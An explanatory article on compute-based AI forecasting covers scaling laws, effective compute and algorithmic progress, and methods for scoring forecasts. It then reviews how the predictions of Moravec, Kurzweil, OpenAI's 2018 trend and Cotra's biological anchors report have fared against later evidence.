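# Scaling forecasts tied to computing power or calendar dates, and how they have fared

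## What these forecasts claim and how they can fail

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence start from computing power. Since about 2010, developers have used several times more computation each year to train their largest AI systems, and systems trained with more computation have generally performed better. Researchers have extended these trends to estimate when AI will reach some milestone. Before 2020, they mostly compared computers with the human brain. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote the "biological anchors" report, the most influential model of this kind. Later examples include Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) and the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues.

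The milestone is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, or transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution. These forecasters define the terms differently, but each named an amount of computation or a year that anyone can later compare with events.

### Counting computation

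The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines it similarly. A FLOP total measures an amount of work, not the speed that chip makers quote in operations per second.

Training compute is the number of FLOP in a model's final training run. It excludes failed runs, small experiments and the computation used to run the model for users afterwards. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives an approximation for language models by counting operations. If a model has N parameters (adjustable values) and trains on D tokens (word fragments), running one token through it takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the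 parameters takes about 4N more per token, so the total is C ≈ 6ND. Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model from 2022, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

The largest training run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that collects data on AI development, puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is some 850 times Chinchilla's total, or nearly three orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten). According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020. Across all kinds of AI model, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4x a year since 2010.

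### From computation to capability

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Researchers score it by its loss, which is high when the model gave little probability to the token that came next. Kaplan's group trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss closely followed a power law, a kind of relation called a scaling law. When they divided the compute well between model size and data, the loss was proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of compute. Using ten times more compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times more compute.

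It also can't continue forever, as Kaplan and colleagues pointed out, because text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect reader. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built that limit into their formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, and the other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. Kaplan's group had recommended spending a tenfold increase in compute on a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann's group found in the same experiments that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as an older model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks. The general shape of the scaling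 law held up, but the recommended split between model size and data, on which a great deal of money depended, turned out to be wrong.

A model's loss doesn't show whether it can write a working program or plan a project. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI also predicted the model's success rate on most groups of problems in a programming test. But GPT-4 reversed the trend on a task where earlier models had got worse with size, and OpenAI conceded that some capabilities remained hard to predict.

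The evidence that more compute lowers loss is much stronger than the evidence that a particular loss brings a particular skill. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them (39%). On the rest, performance jumped suddenly, fluctuated, declined or showed no trend. They caution that better techniques may fix some of this. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a more favourable finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, that loss does correspond to capability as long as the pretraining data stay the same. But developers change their data often, so this finding is of limited help in forecasting a decade ahead.

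### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with the same amount of training computation because its developers knew something new about training. Gains like this are called algorithmic progress, which is measured by how much the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls each year. If it falls to a third in a year, algorithmic progress is 3x a year. The name is a little misleading because the usual measure also includes gains from better data.

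Forecasters calculate effective compute by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple version of the calculation, in which computation per dollar grows about 1.5x a year, spending on hardware about 2.5x, and algorithmic efficiency about 3x. The product is 11.25x a year, rounded down in the paper to 10x, or one order of magnitude. Without the algorithmic gains, growth is a bit under 4x a year.

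Algorithmic progress is the least certain part of these forecasts. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports published estimates from 3x to 60x a year. The usual method is to find models that reach the same score with less and less training compute, but there are few such models, and developers often keep their compute totals secret. In February 2026 Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gave a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, and said that his guess might change from day to day. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) suggests that algorithms play a smaller role at the frontier. In its decomposition, compute increased by close to 5,000x, while improvements that all developers shared contributed a gain of only 7.5x.

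A deeper problem with treating efficiency as a separate multiplier is that its size seems to depend on compute. An earlier estimate put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000x. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that figure by removing innovations from small models to measure each one's contribution. Even after adding estimates from the literature, they got less than 100x at small scale. Most of the missing gain seems to come from innovations that help more as compute rises. The main one was the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9x at an easy loss target to 29x at a harder one.

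If that is right, a forecaster who multiplies compute growth by algorithmic growth is partly counting the same thing twice, and a slowdown in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. However, as Epoch AI's essay points out, the experiments were small, using no more than about 10^18 FLOP, and Gundlach's group extrapolated the results across five orders of magnitude, up to 10^23 FLOP.

### The arrival-time formula

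With these pieces in hand, the core of a compute-based forecast is one line:

years to arrival = log10(required effective compute / available effective compute) / log10(yearly growth factor)

The number of years to a milestone is the gap in orders of magnitude divided by the number of orders of magnitude that developers cover in a year. Suppose a milestone needs a million times the effective compute of today's best model, a gap of six orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 4x a year, developers cover 0.6 of an order each year and reach the milestone in about ten years. If it grows 10x a year, they reach it in six.

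| Yearly growth in effective compute | Gap of 1 OOM | Gap of 3 OOMs | Gap of 6 OOMs | Gap of 9 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1.7 years | 5.0 years | 10.0 years | 14.9 years |
| 5x | 1.4 years | 4.3 years | 8.6 years | 12.9 years |
| 10x | 1 year | 3 years | 6 years | 9 years |

If effective compute grows 10x a year, overestimating the requirement tenfold makes the forecast only one year too late. An error in the growth rate shifts the date more when the gap between current and required compute is wider. If training compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic progress contributes another 2x to 50x a year (Ho's interval), a gap of six orders of magnitude closes in about two and a half to six years.

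The formula also assumes steady growth. If effective compute grew 10x a year for three years and then slowed to 4x, the six-order gap would take eight years instead of six. The requirement is also a guess. Cotra dealt with this by estimating it as a probability distribution, which gave her a range of dates with probabilities attached.

### Three kinds of claim

A date calculated from the formula depends on two other claims. Different observations count against each of the three, so it helps to consider them separately.

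The first kind of claim is about inputs, such as how much companies will spend, what chips will cost, or when the largest training run will reach 10^27 FLOP. These claims are the easiest to check because someone can count the dollars or the chips, and a total well above or below the forecast counts against it. Still, outsiders often rely on estimates. OpenAI, for instance, refused to publish GPT-4's training compute, citing competition and safety.

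A compute-indexed forecast links a given amount of compute to a given capability, without a date. A hypothetical example is that a model with 10^30 FLOP of effective compute, in 2020 terms, will be able to do a researcher's job. This forecast fails if developers pass that level and the capability is missing, or if the capability appears at a thousandth of that level. If nobody ever trains such a model and the capability doesn't appear, the forecast remains untested.

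The words "effective" and "in 2020 terms" make a forecast somewhat harder to refute. If the predicted capability hasn't appeared, a defender can say that algorithms improved less than people thought and that the threshold is still ahead. To prevent this, a forecaster has to fix the reference year and the measure of efficiency in advance, and decide which computing to count. Reasoning models have made that decision harder because they do much of their computing while they answer.

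Date-indexed forecasts give the year by which a capability or event will come. If the year passes without it, that counts against the forecast. An event that comes much earlier than the forecaster thought likely also counts against it, though people tend to forget this when they praise a cautious forecaster.

### What one outcome can show

Most serious forecasters give probabilities, so a single outcome rarely refutes them. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. A median date of 2035 means even odds of the event coming before or after then, not a prediction that it will happen that year. People treat a forecast as refuted for practical purposes only when the forecaster gave an extremely low chance, say one in ten thousand, to something that then happened, and the exact cutoff is a convention.

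An outcome can still give us reason to trust one forecaster more and another less. For example, suppose two hypothetical forecasters, Ruth and Omar, estimate the probability that any company will finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP by the end of next year. Ruth says 10% and Omar says 40%.

- If it happens, Omar had given the event four times the probability that Ruth had. This ratio, 4 to 1, is the likelihood ratio. A reader who began with equal trust in both should now favour Omar's view of things by 4 to 1, or 80% to 20%.
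- If it doesn't happen, Ruth had given that outcome 90% and Omar 60%, a ratio of 1.5 to 1 in Ruth's favour. The same reader moves only to 60% for Ruth.

The conclusion also depends on how much the reader trusted each person beforehand. Someone who favored Ruth by 9 to 1 would still favor her by 9 to 4 after the event happened. The comparison covers only these two people, and both of their estimates might have been too low. The best estimate might have been 75%.

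More outcomes help distinguish the two forecasters, because the ratios multiply. Suppose Ruth and Omar gave the same pair of probabilities on five unrelated questions, and two of the five events happened. Each event that happened favors Omar by 4 to 1, and each that didn't favors Ruth by 1.5 to 1. The combined ratio is 4 × 4 / (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), or about 4.7 to 1 for Omar. This calculation assumes the questions are independent, which they seldom are in AI. A chip shortage could delay all five events, and the five outcomes would then provide little more information than one.

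Scoring a forecast requires agreement on what happened. A forecast has resolved when its stated criterion settles the outcome. OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss resolved when the training run finished and the company could measure the loss. A forecast of "AGI by 2025" with no test attached has come due but remains open to dispute. One person can point to mathematical results and another to office work that the systems still get wrong, so whether the forecast counts as a hit or a miss depends mostly on the judge's definition of AGI.

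In 2026 it is too early to judge a forecast with a median in the 2050s, but parts of it may be checkable if its author also stated how fast spending would grow or algorithms would improve in the years up to now. A forecast that something will happen "by 2040" can come true on any day before then, but it can't fail until 2040 is over.

### Right mechanism, wrong date, and the reverse

A forecaster can be right about what drives progress and still get the date badly wrong. For example, she might correctly judge that a milestone needs six orders of magnitude more effective compute, but expect effective compute to grow 3.6x a year when it actually grows 10.7x. She would then predict the milestone in 10.8 years, and it would arrive in 5.8.

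Those two growth rates come from Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, who argues that something very similar happened to Cotra. He says she was right that more compute would drive progress and roughly right about spending and chip prices, but her estimate of algorithmic progress was far too low. His argument about the inputs is good. His verdict on the date is less secure, because he compares Cotra's forecast of the 2050s with what forecasters now expect rather than with an actual arrival date.

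Forecasters can also overuse this defence. If they respond to every missed date by changing the growth rate or raising the requirement, but never question the mechanism, no observation could count against the mechanism. The defence is more convincing when the forecaster published the separate parts in advance, so that others can see which one failed.

A forecast that gets the date right can rest on worse mistakes than one that misses it. Someone who assumes a gap of six orders of magnitude and growth of 4x a year predicts that a milestone will arrive in ten years. If the gap is actually ten orders and growth is 10x, the milestone still arrives in ten years, even though both assumptions were wrong. The capability might also come by another route. Ho observed in the same February 2026 essay that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought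 better data was the more likely explanation. A forecaster who had predicted that year's gains from larger training runs would have been right about the gains but wrong about their cause, and would have had little reason to trust the same method for the following year.

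## Forecasts from before 2020 that came due in the 2020s

The first forecasters to estimate the computing power needed for human-level AI had no scaling laws, so they started with the brain. They estimated how many operations it performs per second, then extrapolated the fall in computing prices to predict when a cheap machine would match it. These estimates cover the speed a computer would need to run an intelligent program, but not the total compute needed to train one.

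### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his estimate on the part of the nervous system that he could compare with his own vision programs. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned in three steps:

- The human retina makes about a million edge and motion detections, ten times a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second.
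- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching all of it takes about 10^14 instructions per second.

The third step is the riskiest, because it assumes that the rest of the brain computes about as densely as the retina. Moravec used chess to check his estimate for the brain. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had chess chips that did the equivalent of about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one thirtieth efficient at chess. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction, so the comparison adds little support for his estimate.

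Moravec (2004) recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his estimate had already moved twice. In the early 1970s he counted switching operations in the brain and got 10^12 per second. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a machine that fast in about ten years. The big delay in his forecast came when it became clear that nobody would pay for such an effort. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, got 10^13, and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. That tenfold increase barely changed his date, since computing had been getting cheaper faster than he had assumed.

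In 1998 Moravec expected home computers to reach 10^14 instructions per second before 2030. Lohn and Musser (2022) report in *AI and Compute*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that a standard laptop at the time needed about a year to do what a machine running at 10^15 operations per second does in a day. That is about 2.7 × 10^12 operations per second, or one thirty-seventh of Moravec's figure. To close the gap by the end of 2029, home computers would have to double in speed about every 18 months. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. If home computers improve at that rate, they will come close to Moravec's figure.

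Specialised chips make the forecast look better. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, has sustained 1.6 × 10^14 low-precision operations per second in training, and Google rented it out for about $3 an hour. Instructions and floating-point operations aren't quite the same, so a few-fold difference in either direction means little. The hardware forecast has held up well for one made almost thirty years ago.

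Moravec expected human-level ability about twenty years later. He pictured human skills as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with chess and theorem proving as the foothills and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction as the peaks. He expected the peaks to be submerged "within another half century", or by about 2048. His *Rise of the Robots* similarly predicted that robots with computers of this speed would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. That forecast hasn't come due.

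Both dates rested on the idea that AI improves at the same pace as the computers available to researchers. Moravec argued that from 1960 to 1990, AI programs ran at about a million instructions per second, and the field made little progress. Then the power available to them doubled every year, and machines began to read text and recognise speech. He also expected factories to train programs on very powerful computers and copy the results into cheaper machines, which is roughly how developers now produce and distribute AI models. But he doubted that anyone would dedicate a $20 million supercomputer to developing one artificial human. Companies now spend far more than that on a single training run, partly because they can run many copies of the result.

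### Kurzweil's hardware date and his bet

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. The result is 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. Kurzweil counted the activity of every connection, whereas Moravec estimated what an efficient program would need to do the brain's job.

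Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 computer to reach it around 2023, although elsewhere in the same essay he put personal computers at around 2020. The appendix to his later book *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, lowers the brain estimate to 10^16 and keeps the 2023 date. He got his dates from a curve fitted to the calculators and computers of the twentieth century:

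log10(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

On this curve, computing power per dollar grows at a rising rate, doubling about every 14 months in 2000 and every 11 months in 2023. Actual growth slowed. According to sources that Lohn and Musser cite, computing power per dollar took three to five years to double in the decade before their brief.

The $1,000 forecast has failed, even under generous assumptions. An A100 cost much more than $1,000 in 2021, but if it had cost that little and performance per dollar had since grown 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI measured from 2023, $1,000 would buy about 1.2 × 10^15 operations per second in 2026. That is a seventeenth of what Kurzweil expected by 2023. Supercomputers reached his figure later than he forecast. The fastest machine of 2010 fell well short of it, but by June 2021 even the tenth-fastest exceeded it.

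Kurzweil had argued that even if his estimate of the brain's computing power were wrong by orders of magnitude, his dates would shift by only a few years. That holds only if growth is as fast as he assumed. A thousandfold error is ten doublings, which would take about nine years at 11 months each, or forty years at four years each.

He said that hardware alone wouldn't produce intelligence. To get the software, he favoured scanning a brain in detail and copying its design, and he expected tiny robots in the bloodstream to do the scanning by 2030. He also suggested that computers would be able to read and understand text by the 2010s and could then work through the world's literature. The route to language models was much closer to this second suggestion.

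In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange typed messages with people and a machine and try to tell which is the machine. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) describes demanding rules for the bet. Three judges each interview one computer and three people, for two hours apiece. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

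Language models have done well in shorter tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, they picked it as the human 73% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time, so they weren't just guessing.

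More time may help the judges. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the model for a person. But the study used the older GPT-4, so the lack of a time limit may not explain the whole difference. In Finland, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games in which judges ended up right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The model met the preregistered criterion for passing. But with so few games, judges moderately better than chance could easily have produced the same result.

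Kurzweil's bet therefore looks much stronger than his hardware forecast, even though he expected the hardware first. But a five-minute test is much less demanding than two hours with a determined judge, and the bet has three years left.

### OpenAI's 2018 trend

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a growth rate of about 11.5x a year. It grew more than 300,000x in total, from the image classifier AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go.

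OpenAI thought the trend could continue "for several more years" if the economic incentive was strong enough. Its reasons were that specialised chips were on the way, that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once, and that the largest runs still used hardware costing only single-digit millions of dollars. It acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the trend. According to *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman went further, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI expected five more years of this growth from proven hardware alone.

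AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, is a natural base for extrapolation. Carey puts its compute at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so the total is about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The table extends the 3.4-month doubling from that figure and from the lower trendline that Lohn and Musser used.

| Date | Extrapolated from AlphaGo Zero | Lohn and Musser's trendline | Largest publicly known run |
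|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) |
| December 2021 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 9 × 10^25 FLOP | below 10^24 FLOP |
| June 2026 | 3 × 10^32 FLOP | 5 × 10^30 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |

The two extrapolations differ by a factor of about 60 because AlphaGo Zero was unusually large for its time. At this growth rate, compute increases 60-fold in only 20 months. Even on the lower extrapolation, the largest run of mid-2026 would have used about 10,000 times as much compute as Grok 4.

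The trend had to break because chips were getting cheaper far more slowly than training runs were growing. If compute per dollar doubles every four years, it grows about 1.2x a year, so spending must grow almost tenfold a year for training compute to grow 11.5x. Within two months of OpenAI's post, Carey calculated that a single experiment, starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, would cost $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, in five to six years. A large technology company would reach its spending limit sooner, in about three and a half to four and a half years.

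Lohn and Musser did the most detailed version of this calculation. They started from Google's advertised prices, which came to about $450 per petaflop/s-day on chips running constantly at full speed, and extended the trendline. The largest model would match the cost of the $3.5 billion National Ignition Facility by October 2022 and the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023. By October 2024 it would cost more than about $450 billion, the yearly cost of the Apollo programme scaled to today's economy. In June 2026 it would cost more than US GDP.

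Cheaper computing would delay the June 2026 date only slightly, to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, or to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Chips would run out earlier, because by the end of 2025 a single model would need every accelerator in every cloud data centre for three years. If Lohn and Musser had underestimated the supply tenfold, this would happen one year later.

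They suspected that the slowdown had already begun, as others had concluded before them. In *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while the trend implied about ten doublings, so the trend had stopped at about the time OpenAI published it.

OpenAI had fitted its trend to only 15 systems, which was part of the trouble. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 and found that training compute doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022. They also saw a separate group of very large models, beginning in late 2015 with an earlier version of AlphaGo, whose compute doubled about every ten months. They argued that OpenAI had mixed the two groups, so the jump to a few very expensive models looked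 like fast, steady growth, but they weren't confident that the groups were distinct. Compute for frontier language models has since grown 5x a year, which is closer to the six-month doubling than to OpenAI's rate or the ten-month doubling.

Brockman's five-year growth forecast came due in 2023 and was badly wrong. But OpenAI had also argued that more compute led fairly predictably to better performance, and the forecast's failure didn't count against that claim. Lohn and Musser were right about the budget but less accurate about what would follow. They expected developers to rely more on better algorithms and specific applications, and advised governments to invest in talented researchers rather than simply outspend rivals on computing power. Developers did improve their algorithms, but they also kept building much larger models at a rate they could afford.

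One of Carey's milestones was the computation needed to simulate a human brain through eighteen years of life, which he estimated at about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, using a middling estimate of the brain's speed. He calculated that the largest experiments would pass this level by early 2022 if OpenAI's trend held. Although growth fell to less than half the rate in that trend, Grok 4 came close to the milestone in 2025, between three and four years later than projected.

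A forecaster can catch this kind of error early by converting compute into money. Epoch AI finds that the cost of frontier training runs has grown 3.5x a year. Chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49x a year, so together they imply that training compute grows about 5.2x a year, close to the measured rate. Costs can't grow 3.5x a year indefinitely either, but they would take almost twice as long to reach the same budget limit as costs growing tenfold a year.

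## The biological anchors forecast of 2020

Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated how fast a computer must be to run an intelligent program. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train one, and then when a developer could afford that much. Open Philanthropy had asked her when human-level AI would arrive. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the foundation's decisions mattered a great deal because it probably controlled most of the money in AI safety.

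TAI stands for transformative AI. Cotra counted a model as transformative if it made the economy grow about ten times faster, at around 30% a year instead of 3%. She imagined that it would do this either by taking over a large share of human jobs or by speeding up science and engineering so much that other inventions raised growth to that rate.

### How much computation training would take

Cotra gave the most weight to estimates that start from the size of the brain. Her central guess was that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times that, or 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second" (a second of experience for a model thinking at human speed), because human designs are probably less efficient. She converted this to about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses, using the fairly stable ratio of operations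 to parameters in existing networks.

The next step was to estimate how much experience such a model would need. This depends on what Cotra called the effective horizon length, roughly how long a model has to run before anyone can tell whether it is doing better or worse. For predicting the next word, that is about a second. For learning a difficult profession, it might be months or years. Her formula was:

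training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second, H is the horizon in subjective seconds and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points, each lasting one horizon. In a worked example, Cotra used K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, so a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs about 6.5 × 10^14 data points, or about two per parameter. If each lasts 8.8 hours, training takes about 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Cotra multiplied whole probability distributions instead of single values and got a median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

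The horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and the estimate varies by a factor of more than ten million across that range.

Cotra argued for long horizons on the grounds that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and that ordinary training is far less efficient. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while human professionals need a few years. Cotra thought developers would therefore have to train models to be good learners, as evolution did with animals, where each test of whether one animal learned better than another took about a generation.

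But she saw several ways around this. People could reward individual steps instead of waiting for the final result, and skills learned on short tasks might carry over to longer ones. A model could also learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into long arguments, which is close to how today's reasoning models work.

She based the other three anchors on different facts about biology:

- **Lifetime.** A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, does 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because existing models already needed far more data than a person does.
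- **Genome.** The human genome holds about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes. If a model needed only that many parameters, it could train on very long horizons for much less computation. Cotra doubted that anyone could soon design such a compact model.
- **Evolution.** Cotra assumed that 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, each with a brain like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, doing about 10^4 FLOP per second. Over 10^16 seconds, they did 10^41 FLOP.

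| Anchor | Median training FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon (median 32 seconds) | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon (median 8.8 hours) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon (median 1 year) | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor suggests | not estimated | 10% |

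The lifetime anchor's median is 10^28 FLOP instead of 10^27 because Cotra adjusted for the fact that nobody had yet built transformative AI. AlphaStar had used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million, and she reasoned that if that much computation were enough, some company would already have built it. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller reductions towards the top of that range. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, 10% of the short-horizon anchor's and less than 5% of each of the others'.

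Cotra chose the weights by personal judgement. She gave an 80% probability that the computing power in the long-horizon estimate, or less, would be enough, but said she could see how someone might put the probability closer to a third. Half of the total weight falls on each side of the medium-horizon anchor's median, so that anchor largely determines the middle of the forecast.

### When developers could afford it

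Cotra then needed three forecasts to convert her FLOP estimates into dates. She published them in the last part of her report, and Hadshar quotes her reasons for them in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

- **Spending.** The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, which meant that spending had to double every six months. It would then double about every two years, to $100 billion in 2040, until it reached 1% of the largest national economy. She based that ceiling on the Manhattan and Apollo projects.
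- **Hardware.** A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and this would double every 2.5 years.
- **Algorithms.** The computation needed would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. She also capped the total improvement at between two and five orders of magnitude.

On these assumptions, a developer in 2050 could spend about $500 billion on a training run at 4 × 10^20 FLOP per dollar, which comes to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. For the medium-horizon anchor, better algorithms would make that compute a thousand times as effective, equivalent to 2 × 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is several times the anchor's median.

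With all the anchors combined, Cotra's best-guess inputs gave a probability of about 8% that enough computation would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. These aren't direct forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, because a developer who could afford the training run might still lack the right data or training method, or might find a cheaper approach that the anchors don't cover. Cotra also left out events that might halt AI research. However, her own median for transformative AI was also 2050, so it was natural to read the output as an arrival date.

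Her range was much wider than that one year suggests. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her best guess for 2036 was 18%, but her conservative assumptions gave 2% and her aggressive ones 45%. Her conservative assumptions put the median at 2090.

In August 2022 Cotra moved her own median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, and put a 35% probability on its arrival by 2036. She had come to think that automating AI research would be enough to make AI transformative, even if it couldn't yet automate most remote work, because the resulting systems could soon do the remaining work. Programming and machine-learning research also seemed easier to learn with short horizons, and the first transformative models might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people.

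She also found that she had underestimated computation per dollar in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. A newer chip was two to three times better value than the one in her estimate, large companies paid two to three times less than the public rental price, and developers were getting more useful work out of each chip. She didn't list faster algorithmic progress as a separate reason, although she expected rising investment to speed up research.

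### Spending and chip prices by 2025

Cotra forecast a $1 billion training run for 2025. No developer has published the cost of the largest run, but we can estimate it. At Google's public rental price, an A100 chip delivered about 2 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2021. If that improved by 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured, a dollar bought a little under 10^18 FLOP in 2025. Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would then have cost about $500 million, or less with a bulk discount. On the public evidence, Cotra's forecast was too high by about a factor of two, but it also covered unreleased models, so a more expensive run may have taken place in secret.

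That is a good result for a forecast made when the largest runs cost a few million dollars. The forecast was also more accurate than her 2022 view that a billion-dollar run by 2025 had become less likely. The median superforecaster in a 2022 tournament expected the largest run of 2024 to cost only $35 million, which Hadshar already counted as wrong in 2023.

Computation per dollar is harder to grade because it depends on whose price and which measure of chip speed one uses. Cotra's original forecast implied 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025, less than half of the rental-price estimate. Her revised figure, which allowed for company discounts, was 3.8 × 10^18, about four times that estimate. The discounts would explain most of the difference. By either measure, she got the growth rate roughly right. She forecast a doubling every 2.5 years, or 1.3x a year, and Epoch AI has observed 1.5x.

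Cotra's original forecast implied a largest training run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP, from a billion dollars of spending at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Five years later, the largest publicly known run, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The forecast came this close because its two errors nearly cancelled out.

This complicates Astral Codex Ten's comparison, which draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, of 3.6x expected growth in effective compute with 10.7x observed. Cotra forecast that spending would grow quickly up to 2025 and slowly afterwards, and 3.6x falls between the growth rates for the two phases. The table gives the yearly growth in each phase, calculated from her inputs.

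| Yearly growth | Cotra's inputs, 2020 to 2025 | Cotra's inputs, after 2025 | Cotra's forecast according to Astral Codex Ten | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 4x | 1.4x | | 3.5x |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3x | 1.3x | | 1.5x |
| Training compute | 5.3x | 1.9x | 2.8x | 3.6x to 5x |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.2x to 1.4x | 1.2x to 1.4x | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 6.4x to 7.5x | 2.3x to 2.6x | 3.6x | 10.7x |

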